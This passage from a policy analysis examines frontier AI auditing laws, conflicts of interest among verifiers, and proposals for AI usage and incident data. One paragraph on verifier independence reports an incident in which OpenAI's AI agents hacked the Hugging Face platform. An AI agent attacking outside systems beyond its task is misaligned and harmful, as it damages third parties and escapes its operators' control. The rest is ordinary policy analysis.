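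Illinois chose to require audits of compliance in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any important departures and assesses the developer's internal controls, and the lead auditor must sign the report. The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the act takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

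The FRONTIER Act would require a similar compliance audit for "large" developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The auditor and developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment could not depend on the findings. Very large developers would need both this audit and an IVO.

The enacted text of SB 813 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026) requires California's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for IVOs by 1 January 2028 and to work out how it will designate and remove them. The agency must consider an applicant's expertise, independence and handling of conflicts of interest. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The law explicitly does not require developers to hire an IVO. It also gives IVOs no right of access, so they will see only what their contracts allow.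 Their annual reports to the agency and the legislature cover their methods and funding but need not include their findings.

| | California SB 813 | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, large developers | FRONTIER Act, very large developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer use a verifier? | No | Yes, every year | Yes, every year | Yes, with reports at least every six months |
| What does the verifier check? | Risks, by methods it proposes | Compliance with the act | Compliance with the developer's own safety plan | Whether the plan and safeguards are adequate |
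| Who picks the verifier? | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, from a licensed list |
| Who learns the result? | Whoever the contract allows | State officials; the public gets a summary | Officials and the public get a redacted report | The Under Secretary gets the full report; the public gets a redacted one |

California's companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. The Government Operations Agency must set up a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) defines this as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. CalMatters notes that individuals will be able to report a registered auditor's misconduct to the agency. The registry may have little to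 govern for now, since as late as July 2026 no California law required an independent AI audit. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that she sees the two laws as the first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits".

Other governments have moved more cautiously. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* only orders a study. It gave a state commission until 1 November 2026 to report on whether a system of independent verification organizations (IVOs) was feasible, what it would cost and, if it was worth building, which agency might license the verifiers. Connecticut has created a pilot in which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. In Europe, developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose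 AI promise to get independent outside evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. Signing is voluntary, and Meta, among others, had not signed by January 2026.

### What SB 813 lost before it passed

In 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney rewrote California's SB 813 to offer AI developers protection from some lawsuits if they accepted checks. The state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model then injured someone, the developer could have defeated the claim by showing that it had a certificate (an "affirmative defense"). Developers stood to gain a great deal, and an injured person would have lost the case even if the certifier had done a poor job.

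An amendment soon weakened the protection to a "rebuttable presumption". The court would assume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but the injured person could still win by proving otherwise. The same amendment required the attorney general to write conflict-of-interest rules for the certifiers. A later version removed the presumption. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so a court may weigh it but neither side gets an automatic advantage. These changes favoured people who might sue and weakened developers' main reason to volunteer.

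The bill then acquired a public commission. By June 2026 it provided for seven members, drawn from AI businesses, academia, civil society, labour and state government, who would write two sets of standards. One set would cover compliance with state law, and a more demanding one would cover best practice. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) records what various groups wanted changed:

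- Encode, an AI safety group, wanted the legislature to choose some of the members, since the governor would appoint most of them. McNerney agreed to give each chamber one appointment.
- The accounting profession came out well. A practising accountant with experience of auditing AI would take the seat meant for the president of the state accountancy board, and the commission would have to consider standards from professional accounting bodies.
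- The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also complained that the bill left the legal force of the standards unclear.

The chamber's objection went furthest. The committee suggested adding working groups or building the commission more fully into a state agency. The final bill dropped the commission, Encode's appointments and both sets of state-written standards. Instead, the Government Operations Agency will consult working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The bill also now explicitly states that nobody has to use an IVO.

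California's bill originally offered developers legal protection for accepting independent verification, but it became law without that protection and without requiring verification. The law still matters because a later one could require audits and rely on the state's list of verifiers. But its passage is weak evidence that the same legislature would pass a compulsory version.

### Who supports verification, and why

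Fathom proposed California's SB 813 and campaigned for it as the bill's sponsor. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes two years spent developing the IVO model, and states that philanthropists fund the group and that it takes no corporate donations. Fathom wants the company that builds a system, the body that tests it and the body that sets the standard to be separate. It also expects developers to volunteer, because verification would earn them public trust and "legal clarity". California offers much less legal clarity now that SB 813 has lost its liability protection.

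A mixed group of organizations joined Fathom in supporting the framework. The Alliance for Secure AI liked that it left technical requirements to experts who could update them. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, called it flexible and market-based. Two child-protection groups, Children Now and Mothers Against Media Addiction, also registered support, as did Oakland Privacy. This looks like one of the unlikely alliances that Trumbull described, though most of these groups have larger priorities.

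Developers came to support independent verification later. In 2024 Anthropic thought that third-party testing would eventually become a legal requirement but that it was too early to know what to test against. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for rules like those for aircraft. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test the most powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block the release of a model that failed. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Illinois bill.

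Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, set out the company's position on SB 813 and AB 1405 in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement for assessments, with uniform rules on assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information, but it will support state laws until Congress acts. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before, and attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities. The endorsement came after the legislature had passed both bills, on the day Newsom signed them, so it cannot have helped much in passing them.

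OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want independent verification. It hopes that states will copy one another's safeguards until they amount to a national standard that Congress can adopt, a process it calls "reverse federalism". OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* lists independent audits among the essential elements of such a standard, along with published safety plans and incident reports. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026). A developer that must meet those three states' requirements anyway would prefer the other states to have the same ones.

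Callander's argument about early entrants suggests that large developers want audits because smaller rivals would struggle to afford them, but the evidence for this is poor. Lehane wants the duties to apply to a few well-funded laboratories and to exempt startups and small developers, which would give smaller rivals an advantage.

The remaining supporters are the organizations that would do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specializes in deception by AI systems, had 15 to 20. The British government's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. In December 2025 eight groups, including METR and the research organization RAND, founded the AI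 Evaluator Forum to agree on shared standards. Many contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for bodies that might conduct audits or sell related services, so their support for a larger auditing profession is partly self-interested. The paper is nonetheless much stricter about auditors' independence than any law passed so far.

### Who opposes it

The opposition in California came mostly from business associations. TechNet, which represents technology companies, argued that developers working across state lines would face several incompatible versions of "best practice". The Business Software Alliance similarly objected to creating a California regime while national and international standards were still developing.

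The associations had more practical objections to AB 1405 in 2025. TechNet, the Chamber of Commerce and two other groups wanted auditors to be professionally certified, to face legal consequences for misconduct and to have a duty to protect trade secrets. They called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked the standards and resources for complicated audits. The Assembly committee concluded that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of a framework for auditors, not a lack of interest in auditing.

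Trade associations that call audits premature without standards have not shown that standards would win their support. When SB 813 proposed a state commission to write standards in 2026, TechNet opposed the bill and the Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless amended. Both groups could still want professional standards and dislike this particular commission.

Other California bills also suggest deeper resistance to independent audits. SB 53, the 2025 frontier safety law, originally required them annually, as did bills on companion chatbots and on bias in medical AI. All of these bills lost the requirement during the legislative process. One promising exception by September 2026 was SB 1119, which the legislature had passed with OpenAI's support. It requires independent audits of companion chatbots that children use. The audit requirement may have survived because children's safety has organized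 support that frontier safety lacks.

### When the developer hires its own examiner

Some critics of independent verification organizations want stricter oversight. The AI Frontiers essay, which the Institute for Law & AI also published, accepts much of the case for private verifiers but objects to letting developers select and pay them. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because insurers would stand to lose their own money if they misjudged the risk.

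California's SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act's compliance audits both try to address the conflict of interest by forbidding payment that depends on the result. SB 813 still lets an independent verification organization charge the developer a reasonable market rate. Brundage and colleagues consider a ban on result-dependent payment necessary but insufficient, because the auditor may still believe that future work or access depends on a favorable report.

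A verifier paid by the developer it examines can lose income by reporting harshly, even if each year's fee doesn't depend on its findings. Suppose the fee is $5 million a year. If a favourable report brings a 90% chance of contract renewal and a harsh one brings 50%, the harsh report costs the verifier 0.4 × $5 million, or $2 million, in expected income the next year.

The small number of frontier developers makes this worse. Rules for auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. If all clients pay the same, an auditor needs at least ten to keep each to 10%, or seven to keep each below 15%. There may be too few frontier developers for every auditor to have that many clients. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI might need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds of client.

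Developers also control things besides money that a verifier needs. METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The inquiry used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, as Stan reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), and it ran on a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. An investigation of this size can therefore depend on the goodwill of the company under investigation, even when the investigator is a nonprofit, although this does not show that METR was lenient.

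Supporters of IVOs argue that competition will keep verifiers careful, since a certificate from a careless one would soon be worthless. This works if the people who rely on the certificate, such as business customers, can tell a careful verifier from a careless one. If they can't, verifiers will compete to please the developers who hire them. Brundage and colleagues fear this kind of "rubber stamping".

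Licensing is a better reply. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would lose its licence if models that it had verified proved too risky, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Suppose the licence is worth $50 million in future business to the verifier in the example. A lenient report protects $2 million, so leniency loses the verifier money on average if it raises the chance of losing the licence by more than four percentage points (2 / 50). That depends on how often the regulator catches lenient reports. Catastrophes are rare, and a poor verifier might work for years before one exposed it. The Under Secretary could improve the odds of catching lenient reports by ordering repeat assessments, which the bill allows at any time.

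The licence would have to be the main check on careless IVOs, because the bill largely protects them from lawsuits. If a model that an IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct, so carelessness alone would not make it liable. Without some protection, few organizations would risk taking the job, since the damages from one catastrophe could bankrupt any of them.

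A more direct solution would stop developers from choosing their verifiers, or from paying them. Insurers could pay instead, a regulator could pay from a common fund, or the whole industry could contribute through a levy. Brundage and colleagues discuss these options but recommend none, because there is little evidence on how well they work. They wanted research on the alternatives to start urgently, with progress towards adopting one by the end of 2026. Governments can also appoint experts themselves. In June 2026, the European Union named 60 independent experts to a scientific panel that advises its AI regulators.

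### Does verification have a constituency?

The first test for a missing backer is whether any firm would gain more than a campaign costs. The frontier market alone may be too small for specialist auditors to pass it. Suppose eight developers each spent $5 million a year on audits, for a total of $40 million. A firm that won a quarter of the work and kept 20% of its fees as profit would earn $2 million a year, or $10 million over five years. That would just repay the $10 million campaign in the earlier example, and only if success were certain. Accounting firms have better prospects because they are already organized and California's registry covers audits of many more AI systems than the few at the frontier. The accounting profession also got changes made to SB 813, which shows that legislators already take its interests into account.

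Developers are the stronger commercial backers. An audit costs very little for a company with billions in revenue, and it could reassure customers and help bring about uniform national rules. But these companies have no obvious reason to pay for audits tougher than those purposes require.

Fathom exists largely to promote independent verification of AI developers, and it pursued SB 813 through several complete rewrites. Fathom is therefore a real constituency for verification, and McNerney served as the political entrepreneur. Neither the child-protection groups nor the broader safety organizations have given verification the same priority.

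Support for verification has been weakest when it was part of a bargain. California's legislators dropped audit clauses from one bill after another, and SB 813 passed as a voluntary scheme. In Washington, most safety groups refused to give up state authority in return for a package that included licensed independent verification organizations. Illinois is the main evidence of stronger support, because its audit requirement survived and the two best-known developers endorsed it.

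Voluntary verification therefore no longer lacks a constituency. Compulsory verification by an auditor that the developer hires nearly has one, although its commercial supporters have not yet had to give up anything they value to get it.

Compulsory verification by someone the developer neither picks nor pays still has no organized backer. The closest the industry has come to endorsing it is Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework, which suggests government or pooled funding so that evaluators need not depend on any one developer. But that suggestion is one item on a list of ways to help the evaluation profession grow, and the framework has each developer engage its own evaluator. Established auditors might lose clients if a regulator assigned the work, and Fathom's model relies on verifiers competing for customers. The FRONTIER Act leaves the matter to future conflict-of-interest rules and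 to the Government Accountability Office, which would report to Congress annually on the IVOs' independence from the industry and any threats to it.

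## Who wants data on how much AI is used, and where?

Independent verifiers can test a model before its release, but these tests don't show how many people will ask it for medical advice or how often the advice will hurt someone. Answering those questions takes exposure data, which insurers, regulators and researchers would all find useful. Members of Congress have introduced several bills on measuring AI's effects on jobs, and the largest developers have endorsed one that would let them share usage figures if they wish. But requiring developers to publish those figures doesn't appear to be a priority for any organized group.

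### Why counts of incidents reveal little about danger

Three quantities determine the number of reported incidents:

reported incidents = share of harms that people report × harms per use × number of uses

Only the number of harms per use measures how dangerous a system is. Suppose that in one year people use a system 10 million times, it causes 100 harms per million uses, and people report one harm in ten. The system then causes 1,000 harms, of which people report 100. The table shows four ways the number of reports could double the next year.

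| What happened | Uses | Harms per million uses | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 100 | 10% | 100 |
| Danger halved, use quadrupled | 40 million | 50 | 10% | 200 |
| Only use doubled | 20 million | 100 | 10% | 200 |
| Only reporting doubled | 10 million | 100 | 20% | 200 |
| Danger doubled | 10 million | 200 | 10% | 200 |

Dividing reports of harm by uses corrects for growth in use, but not for changes in how likely people are to report harm. Suppose the first year had 10 reports per million uses. The next year's rate would stay at 10 if only use had grown, and fall to 5 if the danger had halved. But it would rise to 20 if the danger had doubled or if people had become twice as likely to report harm. So data on use show the trend in danger only when the share of harms that people report stays about the same, or when a law makes reporting nearly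 complete.

### A test with self-driving cars

California has such a law for self-driving cars. Every company that tests them on public roads must report each collision within ten days and its total autonomous miles each year. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used these records to check how much they could learn from press reports alone. They took the press reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI failures.

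The researchers sorted each month into one of six phases twice, once using the press-based incidents and once using the official collisions. The phases range from no evidence of harm, through rapid expansion, to harm that is rare and under control. The two results agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement on which 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement, divides the excess over chance by the largest possible excess: (15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7) = 0.062.

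The two records diverged for the robotaxi company Cruise, which suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the official record dropped to almost none, from six to eight a month. The press-based series rose slightly over the same period because the suspension attracted so much coverage.

Abraham and colleagues had mileage data for the four years from December 2020, in which they counted 39 press-reported incidents and 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. They compare this with a national figure of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers, though they advise caution. The comparison is worth very little. Companies filed 793 official collision reports in California between 2019 and early 2025. If even half fell within the four years, the official rate would be about 17 per million miles, ten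 times the press-based rate. The press-reported incidents also came from several states, but all the miles were driven in California.

The researchers also report that raw counts rose by 0.006 a month, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles a month. They read this as a sign that more driving, rather than more danger, accounts for the number of incidents. However, neither trend is statistically significant, and the two cover different periods. The counts go back to 2014, but the mileage data cover only four years, and within those years the counts also drifted slightly downwards. The kappa result is therefore much better evidence against relying on press counts than the difference in trends.

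Most AI systems have no meter that records how much they are used. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had to estimate use from the number of stars that programmers gave to eight deepfake projects on the software site GitHub. In 2025 the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, a record, yet the risk adjusted for use was close to its historical average again because the number of stars had multiplied. The researchers leave open whether deepfakes had become less dangerous per use or the star count had simply grown faster than the incidents.

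They suggest that panels of experts could make up for missing data. As a demonstration, they used incident reports to work out when Waymo and Cruise had expanded in California. The same paper analyses the official record, so this was not a blind test. Robotaxi use is also easier to track than deepfake use, because only a few well-known companies run robotaxis, whereas anyone can run a deepfake tool.

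### Estimating the danger of chatbots

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for cases where official figures are missing. The analyst writes a precise question that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using direct measurements if they exist, a combination of indirect sources if they don't, and expert judgement as a last resort. If experts cannot narrow the range to within a factor of a hundred, the analyst should give no estimate. The analyst uses the trends in harm and exposure to place the problem in one of four categories, or in a fifth, "unclassifiable", if either trend is too uncertain.

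| | Use is growing | Use is shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use is rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use is falling | Mitigating | Receding |

Their main example concerns Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They wanted to know in how many of these conversations the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, in 2024 and in 2025. No public source has the answer, so they built it up in steps:

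1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. The researchers took 18% of these as American and scaled the result up for other chatbots, using each one's share of web traffic. That gave about 34 million American weekly users at the start and 243 million at the end.
2. OpenAI had disclosed that about 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applied to all chatbots, this gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
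3. OpenAI had also published how often its models gave undesired responses in difficult conversations of this kind. From this the researchers inferred a failure rate of 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The result was about 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.
4. The share of conversations that went badly therefore fell from 60% (2.4 / 4) to 33% (4 / 12), while exposure tripled.

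This is a "mitigating" case because harm per use is falling while use is growing. To allow for error, the researchers assumed that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, and simulated many combinations. The case was "mitigating" in 58.6% of them, "unclassifiable" in 31.6% and "escalating" in 9.8%.

A reader of the news would have got a different impression. In the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organization, the researchers found one person harmed in 2024 and four in 2025, after they removed duplicates and general stories. The estimated number of bad responses rose as well, by two thirds, so a lower rate did not mean less harm overall. (A bad response is also not the same as an injury.)

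The estimated fall in the rate comes entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models, because dividing harm by exposure cancels out the number of users and leaves only OpenAI's failure rates. The estimate uses those same rates for every other company's chatbots. The classification is therefore a poor guess about chatbots in general, though a reasonable one about ChatGPT. As of May 2026, Google had not published how many Gemini users have such conversations. Character.AI, a service popular with teenagers, offers chatbots that tend to agree with their users and may respond quite differently from ChatGPT.

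The method works less well for deliberate harm. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers do not disclose how often they try, and failed attempts go unreported.

### Spending as a substitute for use

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, an insurance study by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), looked for AI's equivalent of road deaths per mile. One of its ratios divides publicly reported incidents by business spending on access to frontier models. From 2023 to 2025, reported incidents roughly doubled while spending grew 25-fold, so incidents per dollar fell to 8.7% of their starting level.

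The study's ratio divides incidents, most of which involve consumers, by spending, which comes from businesses. If business use grows faster than consumer use, the ratio falls even when no consumer is any safer. Companies also prefer not to publicize their AI failures, and Trout and colleagues suspect that journalists report a shrinking share of failures as these become routine. Falling prices push the ratio up, because a dollar buys more use than it did in 2023.

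The result depends heavily on the choice of proxy. When the researchers averaged several measures of incidents and of use, the ratio fell to 19.6% of its 2023 level. When they compared OpenAI's content-moderation actions with the number of ChatGPT messages, it fell only to 87.5% between 2024 and 2025. This second ratio is also flawed, because moderation actions partly reflect how hard a company looks for abuse, but both of its figures come from the same company. The researchers call their overall conclusion "directional but not definitive".

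The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), whose business is AI insurance, led the study. AIUC gains if insurers and their customers believe that AI risks are measurable and manageable. Several co-authors work for insurers or brokers, one works for Anthropic, and one works for OpenAI. But the study also warns that the worst incidents are becoming more severe, and its appendix discusses the weaknesses of the ratios at length, so it is not simply an advertisement.

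### What counts as one use?

Car use is measured in miles and vaccine use in doses, but most AI systems have no obvious unit of use. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) shows that deepfakes could be counted in several ways: by the files people make, the people who see them, or the situations in which a fake could do damage. An estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many individual hiring decisions AI shapes.

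Hospitals are the hardest case in his account. A hospital could count every model output, every decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, or every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. Suppose 20 patients come to harm in a month with 100,000 outputs, 5,000 AI-assisted decisions and 1,000 encounters. The harm rate is 0.2 per thousand outputs, 4 per thousand decisions or 20 per thousand encounters. If the hospital then installs software that doubles the number of outputs by adding background alerts, the rate per output halves even if patients are no safer.

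Santoro thinks better record-keeping could make it possible to count AI-assisted decisions. Even with a rate of harm, showing that AI caused the harm would require a comparison with patients whom doctors treated without AI. He also wants hospitals to break the figures down by race, gender and insurance status, since an average can hide a group that fares much worse.

Use of general-purpose models is also hard to measure. Counting users gives the same weight to someone who asks one question a week and someone who runs AI agents all day. Counting tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, is a better measure of the volume of work. But Trout and colleagues point out that newer "reasoning" models can use many times more tokens for a slightly better answer. A regulator would probably need different units for different kinds of harm.

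### What developers publish and what laws require

Developers already release some usage figures voluntarily. OpenAI has announced how many people use its products each week, and Google has announced Gemini's monthly users. Anthropic reports how many accounts it bans, and its Economic Index breaks down conversations with its Claude models by task and place. OpenAI's figure on suicidal conversations shows that a developer can produce data on exposure to a particular danger. However, each company decides what to count and when to publish, so the figures are rarely comparable.

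Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton made a more systematic proposal in an early essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They wanted AI companies to publish reports like those social media companies use to quantify harmful posts. For each type of harmful output, a company would define it, state how often users encountered it and describe what the company did about it. They wanted policymakers to compel any companies that refused. They observed that the EU's draft AI Act contained about a dozen transparency duties for developers of foundation models, none of which concerned use.

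Existing laws provide only fragments:

- California's vehicle rules supply a full denominator, but only for test driving.
- The EU's Digital Services Act makes online platforms publish how many people in the EU use them, because its strictest duties start at 45 million users. One total for a whole service does not reveal how many of those people asked for medical advice.
- The EU AI Act tells providers of high-risk systems to collect data on how their products perform after sale. It prescribes no method of analysis, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, and the EU has postponed its high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest, The National Law Review reported in July 2026.
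- California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, SB 243, will make operators report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. Without the number of conversations, a rise could mean more users, more distress or better detection.

### The bills on AI and jobs

Most proposals in Congress concern employment. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* found six bills on AI and jobs from the year to March 2026, and better data was one of their two main aims. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would make reporting the data compulsory. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced it in November 2025, according to Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025). A bipartisan House group followed in June 2026, according to the Office of Congressman Steven Horsford's *Horsford Introduces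 Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026).

Large companies would have to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled, according to Foley & Lardner's *Navigating Workplace AI When Federal, State Policies Clash* (2026). The reports would cover AI's effect on jobs, but not how much companies use it. GovAI also doubts that anyone can reliably attribute a layoff to AI.

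Other bills would use surveys or voluntary reports. The AI DATA Act would require the Census Bureau to ask about AI in an existing business survey every quarter for ten years, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young (2026). A survey can show how many firms use AI, but the firms may not know how often their employees use it or for what. A bill from Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would encourage companies to share data on their AI adoption and require them to disclose when AI was a factor in a mass layoff, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reported experts' view that AI's main effect on work may be to change people's tasks, which layoff figures would miss.

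The U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) comes closest to providing exposure data. It would let developers and their business customers give the Department of Labor figures on AI use by task (such as writing, coding and research), place and adult age group. Warner and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the bill on 30 April 2026, and the Senate referred it to the committee that handles health, education and labour.

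The bill protects the companies in several ways. It would bar them from submitting trade secrets, or anything that a contract or their own policies promise to keep private. The figures would be at least three months old and exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the public database would not attribute them to particular companies. No federal agency could treat a company worse for declining to take part.

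Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support the bill, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI's Impact, Guide Lawmakers* (2026). So do the Business Software Alliance and one safety group, the Alliance for Secure AI. The companies' support is weak evidence that they would accept a mandate, because the bill requires nothing of them. Warner would require employers to report layoffs but only invite developers to report AI use.

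Even if every developer took part, the bill might not supply a denominator. Developers would report the "distribution" of interactions, which they could give in percentages. If total interactions tripled and medical questions stayed at 5% of them, the number of medical questions would also triple, but the percentages would not show it. The bill also leaves out children, and its figures are pooled, so no one could use them to compare developers' rates of harm.

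Two further efforts might produce more data. In New York, a bill called the AI Labor Information Act would make private employers report how AI affects their workforce and business practices. Labour leaders have urged the governor to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). In Washington, senators moved in September 2026 to have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 2026). A duty to report usage would fit naturally in such a disclosure law.

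### Who would gain, and why they don't campaign

Insurers have the clearest financial interest in this data. Many existing policies neither include nor exclude damage caused by AI, so insurers may have to pay for losses they never priced. But insurers can protect themselves without a new law. Santoro reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their AI coverage. Insurers can also get the data privately. Trout and colleagues want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents, but they advise insurers to get usage data through partnerships with developers.

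A private arrangement suits an insurer better than a public mandate because the insurer can learn how much a particular customer uses AI, which national totals cannot show, without competitors getting the same information. In Olson's terms, the insurer can buy the benefit for itself, so it does not need to pay for a public good.

Regulators could use usage data to decide which risks to address first. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) list data that governments could request, including the number of users and the volume of use by industry, region and purpose. They acknowledge that an agency needs staff to analyse the data. An agency with broad powers may be able to collect it without a lobby's support. The UK's Office for National Statistics can already compel businesses to answer surveys under the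 Digital Economy Act 2017, which Stein and colleagues suggest as a model.

Researchers are the most open about wanting the data. Mengesha and colleagues surveyed 44 people who work on AI risk and safety, and 95% said they would use the results of this kind of monitoring if the methods were sound. This group is small, has little money for lobbying and was likely to say yes. The recent studies also overlap considerably in authorship. Sean McGregor, whose 2021 paper introduced the AI Incident Database, co-wrote both monitoring papers and the insurance study, and Santoro advised a related project. The three papers and one essay may therefore suggest broader demand than there is.

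The largest developers might also gain from usage data. Suppose one developer has 500 million users and 100 reported incidents, and a rival has 20 million users and 10 incidents. The larger company looks ten times worse by count, but its rate is 0.2 incidents per million users, against the rival's 0.5. It has good reason to publish its number of users, but much less reason to want a law that would also make it publish in years when its rate looks bad.

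Labour leaders have campaigned for data on AI, as the New York bill shows, but their interest is in jobs. According to MacKenzie's *New AI Bill Gathers Data on AI's Jobs Impact*, ARI also backed the Hawley–Warner bill. Neither interest leads directly to figures on how many teenagers confide in chatbots.

### Objections to a mandate

Figures on use by industry or region could reveal trade secrets by showing competitors where to find customers, as Stein and colleagues concede. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the market is already too concentrated, so one company's loss may benefit consumers. A law could also require only old or rounded figures, or let a regulator see each company's numbers and publish only totals. But if only totals were published, outsiders could no longer check which company's product was more dangerous.

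Collecting usage data raises privacy concerns because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. But a regulator needs only counts, which a company can estimate from a sample. If software correctly classifies 100,000 randomly chosen conversations and flags 150 of them (0.15%) as concerning suicide, the true share is very likely between about 0.13% and 0.17%, which is precise enough for most purposes. Somebody still has to check the software on real conversations. Figures for a small town or a rare illness could also identify individuals, so a mandate would need a minimum group size.

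Exposure data are cheaper to produce than reports on harm, because companies can count medical questions without judging the answers. Reports on harm require medical, legal and financial experts to judge whether answers were right, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

**Liability.** A company that publishes how often its product fails gives evidence to anyone who sues it. Usage figures alone are less damaging, but they could still show that a company knew millions of people were relying on its chatbot for medical advice. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that exposing poor performance is the purpose of the reports. That benefits the public but won't reassure a company's lawyers, which helps explain why the industry supports only a voluntary scheme.

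Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on a private computer, where no developer can track its use. Most people will probably prefer cloud-hosted versions, and the hosting companies could report how much those are used. Their figures would still miss many of the people who most want to avoid detection.

There is no agreed unit for measuring AI use, which is a reason to start with a few important uses, such as medical questions or conversations about self-harm. An imperfect unit can still show a trend if it is used consistently and its errors stay about the same from year to year.

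### Does exposure data have a constituency?

Insurers would gain from data on AI use but can buy it privately, and the largest developers can publish flattering figures without a law. It isn't clear that either would recover the cost of campaigning for mandatory reporting. Companies that sell monitoring software might, but none has become a significant lobby.

No group seems to rank mandatory usage data among its top demands either. Labour leaders and ARI have supported mandatory reports on jobs, and the Alliance for Secure AI has endorsed voluntary reports on use. Most people who argue for usage data as a safety measure are academics or maintainers of incident databases.

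The third question, whether support survives a bargain, has hardly come up for usage data. Audits and incident reports were prominent in the 2026 negotiations over preemption because some groups valued them. Compulsory usage data played no visible part in those negotiations, and the Workforce Transparency Act never contained a duty that anyone could trade away.

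## Who wants AI incidents to be reported and shared?

Calculating a rate of harm means dividing the number of incidents by the amount of use, so it requires both incident reports and usage data. Incident reporting has much stronger support than sharing usage data, but the support depends on who will read the reports. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers to report some incidents to government, and OpenAI has asked California to broaden its law. Developers share some security information with each other under private agreements. Hardly anyone is campaigning for a general duty to publish incident reports.

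### How the July 2026 incident became public

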